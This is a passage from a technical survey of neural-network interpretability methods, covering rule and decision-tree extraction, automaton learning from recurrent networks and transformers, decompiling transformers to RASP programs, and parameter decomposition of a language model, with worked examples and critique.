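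One unit in the second hidden layer of this retrained network behaved very differently from a switch. It was above 0.88 when the second half of the function held, at or below −0.99 when the first half held, and between these limits otherwise. The answer is yes at both ends of this range, so no single threshold can describe the unit. Across the 20 functions, extraction with only one threshold per unit became much less accurate when the team had removed connections without the penalty. With fewer connections, each remaining unit had to represent more of the logic, and two levels were no longer enough. Adding the penalty solved this problem, but the team could then remove far fewer connections.

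Retraining also made it worthwhile to look inside the networks. González and colleagues extracted rules using a quarter of the possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Without retraining, DeepRED was not significantly better than a decision tree learned directly from the inputs and answers. After connections were removed, it was better on 16 of the 20 functions.

Every version failed on the eight-input parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. DeepRED had earlier recovered parity from a network that its developers wired by hand so that each unit combined a few results from the previous layer. González and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to compute parity perfectly, but the extracted rules were right on at most half of the unseen inputs. Evidently, a network can compute a function that has a simple layered structure without having that structure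 itself.

### Rules over image filters

Rules about single pixels would mean little, so rules for an image network have to refer to something inside it. NeSyFOLD uses the network's filters, each of which scans the picture for one learned pattern. It marks each filter in a late layer as on or off for every picture, learns rules that predict the class from these marks, and names the filters after the objects they respond to. For example, a rule might classify a room as a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on and the bed filter is off. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, report that a special training method often makes such rule sets more than 60% smaller.

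Naming filters also relies on the second assumption of M-of-N, which is harder to justify here. KBANN's units had meanings before training, whereas a filter gets its name after training, from the images that activate it most. If the filter also responds to something unrelated, as units in vision networks often do, the rule can predict the network's answer correctly but misstate the reason for it.

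### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) uses a tool of the same name to find individual rules without naming the units or describing the whole network. Each rule has the form "if certain units in one layer have certain values, the network gives a particular answer." The tool learns a decision tree from the units' values and keeps only the branches on which all training examples have the same outcome. The closest measure to fidelity for such a rule is precision, the share of the cases it covers in which its prediction is right. Recall is the share of all relevant cases that the rule covers.

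The first three rules in the table come from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The other two come from CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions, and predict whether it will correctly tell a car from a truck. All five rules had a precision of 100% on the training examples.

| The rule predicts | Conditions | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
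| Digit is correctly read as 2 | 15 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Digit is correctly read as 5 | 12 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Digit is misread | 7 | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| CLIP is right | 6 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule. It takes the region of inputs and unit values that the rule's training examples span, and a separate program searches that region for an input that would make another answer score higher. The proof for the 5 took 15 seconds. For the 2, the program ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three. When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary until only one training example is left. A proof for a single example always succeeds, so the value of a proof depends on the size of the region it covers.

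The rule for the 5 doesn't explain how the network recognises a 5, because its conditions concern the last layer, whose ten units are the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the others. Eight of these nine limits are below 2,202.6, so for those eight digits the rule merely repeats that 5 has the higher score, which is how the network chooses its answer.

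The rule for misread digits comes from the previous layer. It catches 30% of the mistakes, and four out of five of its warnings are right. A monitoring system could use such a rule even though nobody knows what its seven conditions mean.

The results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the CLIP rules have potential. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the new images correctly and 49 incorrectly. The rule for correct answers held for 69 of the 100 and 34 of the 49, or 69% of each group, so it did not distinguish between them. This is probably because Prophecy selected from 263,168 unit values using only about 350 training images. With so many values, a few thresholds will separate almost any two small groups of images by chance.

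## Extracting rules from a network's answers

Rules for hidden units go wrong when the units don't act as on/off switches or don't represent the concepts they are named after. Pedagogical methods avoid both problems because they use only the network's answers. They also work on any network and on other kinds of models, but their rules don't describe how the network computes its answers.

### Growing a decision tree

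A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Programs that learn trees from data do badly near the bottom of the tree, because every test divides the examples and the last tests rest on only a few. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, noted that anyone with a trained network can generate as many extra examples as they like and let the network label them. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

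1. Run the network on its training examples and replace the correct answers with the network's.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach a leaf, generate more inputs that would reach it, and label them with the network. Draw each value at random from the values that feature takes in the training data.
4. Choose the leaf where reach × (1 − fidelity) is largest. Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone.
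5. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers at that leaf, then try to extend it to an M-of-N test.
6. Replace the leaf with this test and two new leaves, and go back to step 3.

TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer on at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. In the original experiments, the tree also stopped growing at 15 tests.

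The five-input network from the first section, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, shows how TREPAN chooses a leaf to split. Suppose all 32 inputs are equally common and the tree so far tests only x₁. When x₁ is false, the network always answers no, so that leaf has a fidelity of 100% and a score of 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. When x₁ is true, the network answers yes on 8 of 16 inputs. Either answer would match the network only half the time, so this leaf scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and TREPAN splits it.

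TREPAN compares tests by their gain ratio:

gain ratio = (H(answer) − H(answer | test)) / H(test)

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The gain ratio is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a test that determines the answer. The search adds one condition at a time and either keeps M the same or raises it by one.

| Test | Yes answers if the test holds | Yes answers if it fails | Gain ratio |
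|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 |
| At least 1 of x₂, x₃ | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0.38 |
| At least 2 of x₂, x₃, not x₅ | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

The finished tree has two tests and gives the same answer as the network on all 32 inputs. It also shows that x₂, x₃ and the absence of x₅ count equally, which is hard to see from the three if-then rules in the first section.

### How well TREPAN did

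Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data. The last two columns show the number of conditions in each tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN conditions | C4.5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 23.8 | 11.2 |
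| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The promoter tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The percentages imply that in about 40% of the cases where the two disagreed, the tree was right and the network was wrong.

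The comparison somewhat favours extraction. Craven and Shavlik wrote in their 1997 article that they had selected their tasks because networks beat ordinary trees on them. Extraction also does not guarantee small trees. On the promoter task in that article, TREPAN's trees averaged 105.5 conditions and C4.5's averaged 7, while TREPAN was 2.4 percentage points more accurate.

### Evolving a set of rules

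*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaced the tree with a list of if-then rules, found by a search that imitates evolution. Each rule compares input values with thresholds or with each other and casts a weighted vote for an answer. The answer with the most votes is chosen, or a default if no rule applies.

The program starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it agrees with the network. It then makes new sets by mixing the rules of two good ones and by randomly changing thresholds, conditions or whole rules, and repeats this for 200 generations. One version also favours sets with few conditions. It prefers sets that no other set beats on both brevity and agreement, so it needs no fixed weighting between the two.

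The team trained small networks on three medical datasets, using only patients whose measurements lay in the middle of the range. They tested the networks and the extracted rules on other patients in that range and on patients with extreme values. The table gives the results for the middle 90% of the data.

| Dataset | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: short rules | Extreme patients: network | Extreme patients: short rules | Conditions without pressure for brevity | Conditions with it |
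|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 101.2 | 13.9 |

Two conditions are thus nearly as good as a network for typical breast cancer cases, though this reflects the dataset as much as the method. It is less clear that a network was needed to find the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly on the correct diagnoses. The rules that imitated a network were more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons when there was no pressure for brevity, but in only 8 of 18 when there was. Imitating a network may help without that pressure because the network smooths over errors in the data that a long list of rules would fit.

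All these figures measure accuracy, although the stated aim is to explain the network. On extreme heart patients, the rules were right 8.7 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.7% of those patients. In the breast cancer test with the middle 80% of the data, the minimum disagreement is 16.6%. A hospital might want to use these rules in place of the network, but they are a poor guide to what the network does with unusual patients.

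### Fidelity depends on the inputs

A fidelity score is an average over a collection of inputs, so it can change when the collection does. For example, the rule "yes if x₁ and x₂" agrees with the five-input network on 28 of the 32 possible input combinations, a fidelity of 87.5%. But if the five inputs are medical test results, and x₂ and x₃ are always the same in real patients, the four disagreements never occur and the rule's fidelity on real patients is 100%.

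Craven found that changing how TREPAN generates inputs affected its fidelity. On three of six tasks, fidelity fell when TREPAN sampled evenly from all possible inputs, because it used its tests on regions where real examples are rare. Using no generated inputs also lowered fidelity on three tasks, but raised it considerably on another of the six, finding faults in telephone circuits. The features in that task depend on one another, and TREPAN draws each value separately, so many of its generated inputs were combinations that real circuits don't produce.

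Kodavanti and colleagues had the same difficulty when they treated the original patient data as unavailable and used random inputs instead. The accuracy of the longer rule sets on typical patients fell from 93.8% to 88.3% for breast cancer and from 87.6% to 83.3% for heart disease. They attribute this to the network being unreliable where it had no training data, since the rules reproduced its answers there.

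Real examples are not always the right choice, however. Predicting how a network will behave in a new hospital, or when an attacker chooses the inputs, requires a description that also holds for unusual inputs. A fidelity score therefore means little unless readers know where the inputs came from.

### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, computing a new hidden state (a list of numbers) from the old state and the current symbol. A finite automaton works the same way but has a fixed set of states, so it can be drawn as a diagram with arrows. Early extraction methods recorded the hidden states a network passed through, clustered nearby states, and treated each cluster as one state of an automaton.

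Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that such automata can be illusions. Two states of a machine count as the same only if every possible continuation leads to the same outputs, and nearby hidden states may not meet this condition. Kolen followed 1,000 states of a small network that started within 0.01 of a single point. They began to give different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range. Some states in the same cluster will eventually diverge no matter how finely the hidden states of such a network are divided.

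Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's of almost the same length. A description that covers wheels of every speed has to match the lengths of the two runs, which no finite automaton can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the description needs an even more powerful kind of grammar. The wheel turns the same way in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle. Kolen acknowledged that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will throw the network away.

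### Queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built automata from the network's answers. They used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* distinguishes two states only when it has found a continuation that leads to different answers.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with the language of strings in which a and b each occur an even number of times. Suppose a network has learned this language. It accepts the empty string and aa, and rejects a, b and ab. Two states, one accepting and one rejecting, can account for these answers, so L* proposes a two-state automaton. In this automaton, b leads from the rejecting state back to itself, so the automaton rejects bb. The network accepts bb, so bb is a counterexample.

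The counterexample shows that a and b must lead to different states, because adding another b makes the second string acceptable but not the first. L* now checks what happens after a further b for every beginning on its list, and proposes three states. The string aba refutes this version, which accepts it while the network rejects it. Checking a further a as well gives the following table:

| Beginning | Accepted as it is? | Accepted after adding b? | Accepted after adding a? |
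|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| a | no | no | yes |
| b | no | yes | no |
| ab | no | no | no |

All four rows differ, so the automaton has four states, one for each combination of odd and even. It now matches the language exactly.

The hard part is finding counterexamples. Each run of the network classifies one string, but no number of runs can prove that an automaton matches the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. They then run the network on strings that the two automata classify differently. If the L* automaton is wrong about a string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, some region contains hidden states that behave differently, and they split it. The method examines the network's hidden states but not its weights.

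This deals with much of Kolen's objection. A poor division of the hidden states can make the search miss a difference, but it can't add a state to the final automaton. The method still can't guarantee a match, because both automata may contain the same mistake.

On networks trained on 54 random languages, the extraction recovered exactly the intended language 36 times within 30 seconds. An older method that splits the range of each hidden value in two had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and had often produced more than 60,000 states by then. Splitting 50 hidden values this way gives 2⁵⁰ possible regions.

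The search for counterexamples also works better than random testing. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise at every nesting depth. Each new counterexample let L* add one more level of nesting. The automata reached a depth of eight with the search, but only two or three with random strings, which are rarely balanced. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training examples.

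The method did not usefully explain a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly, yet within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, which predicted the network's answers little better than chance. If a network has not learned a simple language, there may be no small automaton that describes its behaviour.

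### Extracting automata from transformers

Transformers have no single hidden state that they update after each symbol, so the search by Weiss and colleagues doesn't apply to them directly. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extended L* to transformers trained on languages that a finite automaton can recognise. It found small, faithful automata when the transformer had learned the language. Some transformers scored perfectly on a common accuracy measure even though they had learned a different language.

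da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, treat nested languages such as brackets, and use only the network's yes or no. They look for counterexamples by random sampling. At the i-th check they try

n = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

samples. If none is a counterexample, they accept the automaton. The chance of ever accepting one that is wrong on more than a share ε of the samples' distribution is then at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first check takes about 370 samples and the tenth about 990.

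An earlier method, VPL*, assumed without checking that a network rejects every string with unmatched brackets. Da Silva and Yovine ran the network on such strings too. For one transformer trained on brackets, the automaton grew from 2 states to 53. In their tests, the grammars from the two methods agreed on all well-formed strings, so the two-state version described those well but was wrong about some of the others, an error that a fidelity score on well-formed strings would have missed.

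*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) starts from a proof that a recurrent network that keeps running totals can exactly reproduce a transformer's attention if each token can attend only to earlier ones. It then approximates the recurrent network with a weighted automaton, a state machine whose transitions have numerical weights. A separate test uses only the model's outputs to check whether the automaton can replace the model. The formal guarantees cover a restricted type of transformer, not language models in general.

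### Must a simpler description be wrong?

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case for interpretable models includes an argument against explaining a network with a simpler model at all, at least where the stakes are high:

1. The explanation is a separate, simpler model that imitates the network.
2. If it gave the network's answer on every input, people could use it instead and would not need the network.
3. So if they still need the network, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs.
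4. On those inputs it misdescribes the network, and someone who sees only the explanation can't tell which inputs they are.
5. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time is not safe to rely on, and neither is a network that people understand only through it.

Rudin concludes that people should train a readable model from the start.

A description can be simpler than the network and still be correct. The two-test tree matches the five-input network on every input and is much easier to read than the weights. Rudin could reply that the tree should then replace the network, and often it should, but an auditor examining a company's network can't replace it. In other cases, the network may have helped produce the readable model, as TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 suggests.

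That advantage is weaker than it looks, because other methods besides C4.5 can train a readable model. In the 1997 article, BBP's single layer of readable weights was more accurate than TREPAN's trees, by 0.5 percentage points on protein-coding DNA and 5.3 on promoters. These results support Rudin's position, although BBP's models are large.

Premise 4 is also open to question. A user who has both models can run both and see whether they disagree on a given case. Disagreements also may not matter much. Craven extracted a tree with four tests from a network that decides whether an elevator should stop or continue. The tree's fidelity was between 89% and 92% under three traffic patterns. In most of the disagreements, the network had rated the two actions as about equally good, so few of them would have delayed passengers much.

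Zhou distinguishes explaining a network from predicting well, and this also limits the argument. Premises 3 to 5 count only against rules meant to explain the network, so they don't rule out a hospital using NeuroRule's rules just to make predictions.

Rudin also objects that even a high-fidelity rule may fail to explain the network, because it may give the same answers while using different inputs. If x₂ and x₃ always agree in real patients, the rule "yes if x₁ and x₂" matches the five-input network on every real patient, and a reader would conclude that x₃ plays no part. But if all the inputs are positive and a laboratory error turns x₃ alone negative, the network's answer changes from yes to no, while the rule still gives yes.

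## Recovering programs and components from trained transformers

A rule extracted from a network's answers can match all of them and still depend on the wrong inputs. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this by working from the weights of ordinarily trained transformers. One rewrites a small transformer exactly as a program and then shortens the program. The other splits each weight matrix of a language model into simpler parts and identifies which parts the model needs for each word.

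### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Friedman and colleagues could print transformers as code because they had restricted the weights during training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did the same for small transformers trained without any restriction. Their programs use a version of the transformer language RASP in which "select" scores every pair of positions instead of marking some of them, and "aggregate" uses these scores as weights in its average. Another operation, "project", turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

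The translation works by multiplying out sums. A transformer's channels start out holding a vector e for the token plus a vector p for its position. An attention head compares the current token t, at position i, with an earlier token s, at position j, by computing

(e_t + p_i)ᵀ·M·(e_s + p_j)

where the matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. Multiplied out, this gives four terms. One of them, e_tᵀ·M·e_s, depends only on the two tokens, so its values fit in a table with a row for each current token and a column for each earlier one. The other terms give similar tables that involve positions. A reader can look up how much attention "a" pays to "b" without knowing what any channel stands for. The tables also avoid an ambiguity in the weights: describing the channels in different coordinates changes e, p and M but leaves every table the same.

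Before each attention or MLP layer, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the channels and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Since the divisor depends on everything in the channels, the token's contribution can no longer be separated from the position's. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed number can replace each divisor without changing the model's answers much. With a fixed divisor of 1, (10, 30) would become (−10, 10), so the assumption fails for a model that relies on scaling large and small vectors to the same size. They prove that the program computes the same function as the transformer when the assumption holds exactly.

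The exact program is usually enormous because it has a separate variable for every route through the network. It starts with two variables, the token and the position. In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new variable from every existing one, which raises the total from 2 to 10. Splitting the MLP layer into one piece per variable doubles the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies it by ten, so a four-layer model has 20,000 variables. The four heads in the last layer compare all pairs of the 2,000 variables that reach them, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

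### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by pruning in stages, first connections between whole heads and layers, then individual routes, then pairs of variables. Each stage expands only what the previous one left. They prune using switches and a penalty per connection, much like the search for circuits in sparse models, but they aim to match the original model's predictions instead of the right answers. A connection that is off carries a constant, which is also learned in training. Last, the software tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple operations from a list, such as "same token", "one position earlier" or "keep only the largest value".

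Decompilation counts as successful if a pruned program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict form of fidelity because the program must make the same prediction as the model at every scored position, so one different token in a long output makes the whole input a failure.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a text, a one-layer model and a four-layer model both came down to three lines, from 56 and 16,201,616 respectively. Slightly simplified, the program is:

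```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

For the letters b, a, n, a, n, a, with one marker before them and one after, the program's first line has an empty list of scores, so it averages evenly over all eight tokens and gives a share of 3/8 for a, 2/8 for n and 1/8 for b. The second line gives each letter a score of 10,000 times its share and ignores the markers. The letter a therefore scores 1,250 more than n, and the third line, which turns scores into probabilities, gives a nearly all the probability. Nothing in the program refers to a position or a length, which explains why the models also work on longer texts than they were trained on. The final programs agreed with the two models on 99% and 100% of inputs.

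Copying a list with no repeated tokens takes two attention steps. The first records at each position the token before it. The second finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token there. For example, when the model is copying 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written 14, it finds the position after the original 14 and outputs 23. Theorists had already proposed this program for the task, and large language models contain attention heads that work the same way.

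The sorting program has five lines, compared with about 300 for one of Friedman and colleagues' programs, but most of its content is in a table with more than 22,000 entries. The table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. This pattern is easy to see in a plot of the table, but a person still has to look at it. The program agreed with its model on 90% of inputs, which is only just enough.

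Most of the published programs need some reading of this kind. Operations from the list replaced 34% of the "select" tables, 30% of the "project" tables and 19% of the MLPs. The replacements can also make a program match its model less closely. One program, which takes three interleaved majority votes, agreed with its model on 92% of inputs after pruning but on only 80% once it used the simpler operations.

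### Which models turn into programs

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Besides algorithmic tasks, they used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correct nesting of brackets. For these, the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
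|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols.

According to an existing conjecture, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues regard their results as the most direct evidence so far that transformers that handle longer inputs contain short programs. They argue that a model that fails on long inputs has probably learned a set of shortcuts that no short program describes. They attribute the failure to decompile such a model to the model itself rather than to their method.

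The results also fit another explanation, in which the method only finds mechanisms that can do without layer normalisation. All five of the languages that generalised but did not decompile needed the true divisors. One of them consists of brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. The program for depth four computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker among the tokens so far. It allows another opening bracket if

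opening − closing < 4·start

The start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with its share amounts to counting brackets, however long the text is. Changing the 4 to a 3 gives a correct program for depth three. So a short program for that language exists, but the method could not recover one from the model, even though the model made no errors on the longer test inputs. The model may work differently, or it may compare shares in this way with some help from the divisor. For another of the five languages, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related version of RASP, so that failure fits the paper's interpretation better.

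The link between generalising and being decompilable also looks weaker when training is repeated from different random starts. Of ten models trained to copy strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all generalised but only seven were successfully decompiled. Of ten trained on interleaved majority votes, two were successfully decompiled although none generalised.

Part of the link comes from the test itself, which requires a program to match its model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a model that doesn't generalise gives erratic answers. Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly beyond 100, and when they required a match only up to 50, three of the six decompiled. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero with fixed divisors, which is better evidence that their computations are tangled. A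 version of the pruning that kept the true divisors also gives the authors' view some support, because most of the models that had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections.

A successful decompilation is thus much more informative than a failed one. The programs are also fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that reached 90% agreement gave the same program. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter yielded seven different pruned networks but only one program. Still, models can solve the same task in different ways. For the strings with unique neighbouring pairs, one model used an MLP to look up triples of symbols, while another used only attention. Sun and Toneva note that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms, so a program that passes the test may not be the only valid description of its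 model.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. *Interpreting language model parameters* looks for readable parts instead. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each part U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with the vector V_c and adds that multiple of the vector U_c to the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

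The two concepts from the first section, stored as A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (−0.8, 0.6), make a small example. Let a matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (2, 1) act on them. It turns A into (1, 2) and B into (2, −1), but none of its four weights shows this. Now split it into two parts:

| | V | U | Rows of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) |
| Part 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−1.6, 1.2) and (0.8, −0.6) |

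The parts add up to the original matrix. Part 1 responds only to A and part 2 only to B, so each input needs only one part. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also give two rank-one parts that add up to it, but each input would need both parts.

VPD looks for parts with four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. An extra part holds whatever is left over, and training keeps it small.
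- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- The output stays the same whichever of the parts that an input doesn't need are switched off, fully or partly.
- Each part is simple. The rank of one ensures some of this, and a penalty discourages parts that many inputs need, because early versions sometimes combined two unrelated jobs in one part.

A second network learns to predict how much each part matters at each token, as a number g from 0 to 1. Each training step multiplies every part by a number between g and 1, then compares the model's resulting predictions with the original ones. A part with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1.

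### Why the test has to be adversarial

A false decomposition can pass a test that switches off, all at once, every part an input doesn't need. In the two-by-two example, an input containing both A and B is (−0.2, 1.4), and the matrix turns it into (3, 1). Adding a third part with V = (−0.1, 0.7) and U = (3, 1), and a fourth that is its exact negative, leaves the sum of the parts equal to the matrix. On the mixed input, part 3 alone gives (3, 1), so the input could appear to need one part instead of two, even though part 3 corresponds to nothing in the original network. Repeating this trick could produce one part for every training example, which would amount to a lookup table.

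Switching parts 1 and 2 back on while leaving part 4 off doubles the output to (6, 2), which exposes the problem. VPD therefore requires the right output for every combination of unneeded parts. With thousands of parts, there are too many combinations to check, and random ones may miss the harmful cases. So VPD searches for the combination that changes the model's predictions most, and training adjusts the parts to reduce that change.

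This requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of separate inputs. If one sentence needs parts 1 to 5 and another needs parts 4 to 9, a model with parts 1 to 9 should still handle both.

### Results on a language model

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on a broad collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices into parts, leaving out the embeddings. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, of which an average token needs 205.

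The table gives the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts on, leftover removed | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
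| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

By the last measure, a model that runs only on the parts it supposedly needs performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. This is a large loss, although such measurements are rare. The only earlier figure the team found was 10%, for a method that replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

The decomposition is only partly robust to adversarial tests, which search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations destroy the model's output. The team wants more robustness but doesn't aim for perfection, because a thorough search can also exploit faint noise from parts that play almost no role. They don't know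 how much robustness is enough for explanations to add up.

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which are wider networks with few active units, each trained to imitate one MLP layer. When all four MLP layers were replaced, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This comparison gave VPD an advantage because it is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained on each layer's output. When both had the same training goal, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but it performed better when the test differed from that goal.

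VPD has a clearer advantage in how stable the number of parts it finds is. When the team raised its capacity eightfold, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders kept splitting their units into narrower ones as their capacity grew. VPD also works on attention layers, where it found functions that several heads share. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query parts changed very little.

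VPD did less well in an outside test by Yan and colleagues, who used it to replace a single matrix in GPT-2. The modified model's predictions never came close enough to the original's for a fair comparison of circuits. A variant they trained to reproduce the matrix's output did better. Their own method, which writes a matrix as the product of two sparse ones, matched the other methods' fidelity with less than 1% of the data and needed fewer connections for the same effect on four tasks. Counting connections favours sparse factors, because each VPD part of that matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs and uses nearly all of them. VPD was also designed for whole models, but its developers give detailed results for only one language model, so the poor result on GPT-2 is a reason for caution.

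### How the model predicts "her"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team again used adversarial tests to keep only the parts that this prediction needs, which left 150. These parts include two main routes. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. When the team removed the part that writes this information, the model's top prediction became "his". The other route detects the verb "lost" in an MLP layer and raises the probability of a pronoun.

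Without adversarial tests, the search kept only six parts, which belong almost entirely to the same two routes. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and also work for "The lady lost". But when a search chose which discarded parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, the 150 parts fell only to 0.443. The six parts can produce the word, but they leave out much of what stops the model from predicting something else. Drori's pruned circuits for pronouns had a similar weakness.

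The team repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. The six-part version of the prince circuit predicts "his" even when given the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

These circuits show how strongly one part influences another on a particular sentence. They don't give the function that connects the parts, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the circuit alone. *Interpreting language model parameters* therefore calls its explanations incomplete.

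### Editing one part by hand

A part that does a single job should allow a precise edit. In the two-by-two example, replacing U = (1, 2) in part 1 with (0, 3) changes the output for A to (0, 3) and leaves the output for B unchanged. The rows of the matrix change from (−1, 2) and (2, 1) to (−1.6, 1.2) and (2.6, 1.8). Because all four weights change, this edit would be hard to find by looking at the weights one by one.

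The team tried the same edit on emoticons. One part in the third layer's MLP is active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its U with the direction that makes the model predict the letter o, so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, which its training had covered, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both. The examples for LoRA came from places where the VPD part was active, so the comparison doesn't include the work of finding and labelling them. The team chose emoticons because several parts seemed specific to them, and most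 behaviours are unlikely to be so easy to isolate.

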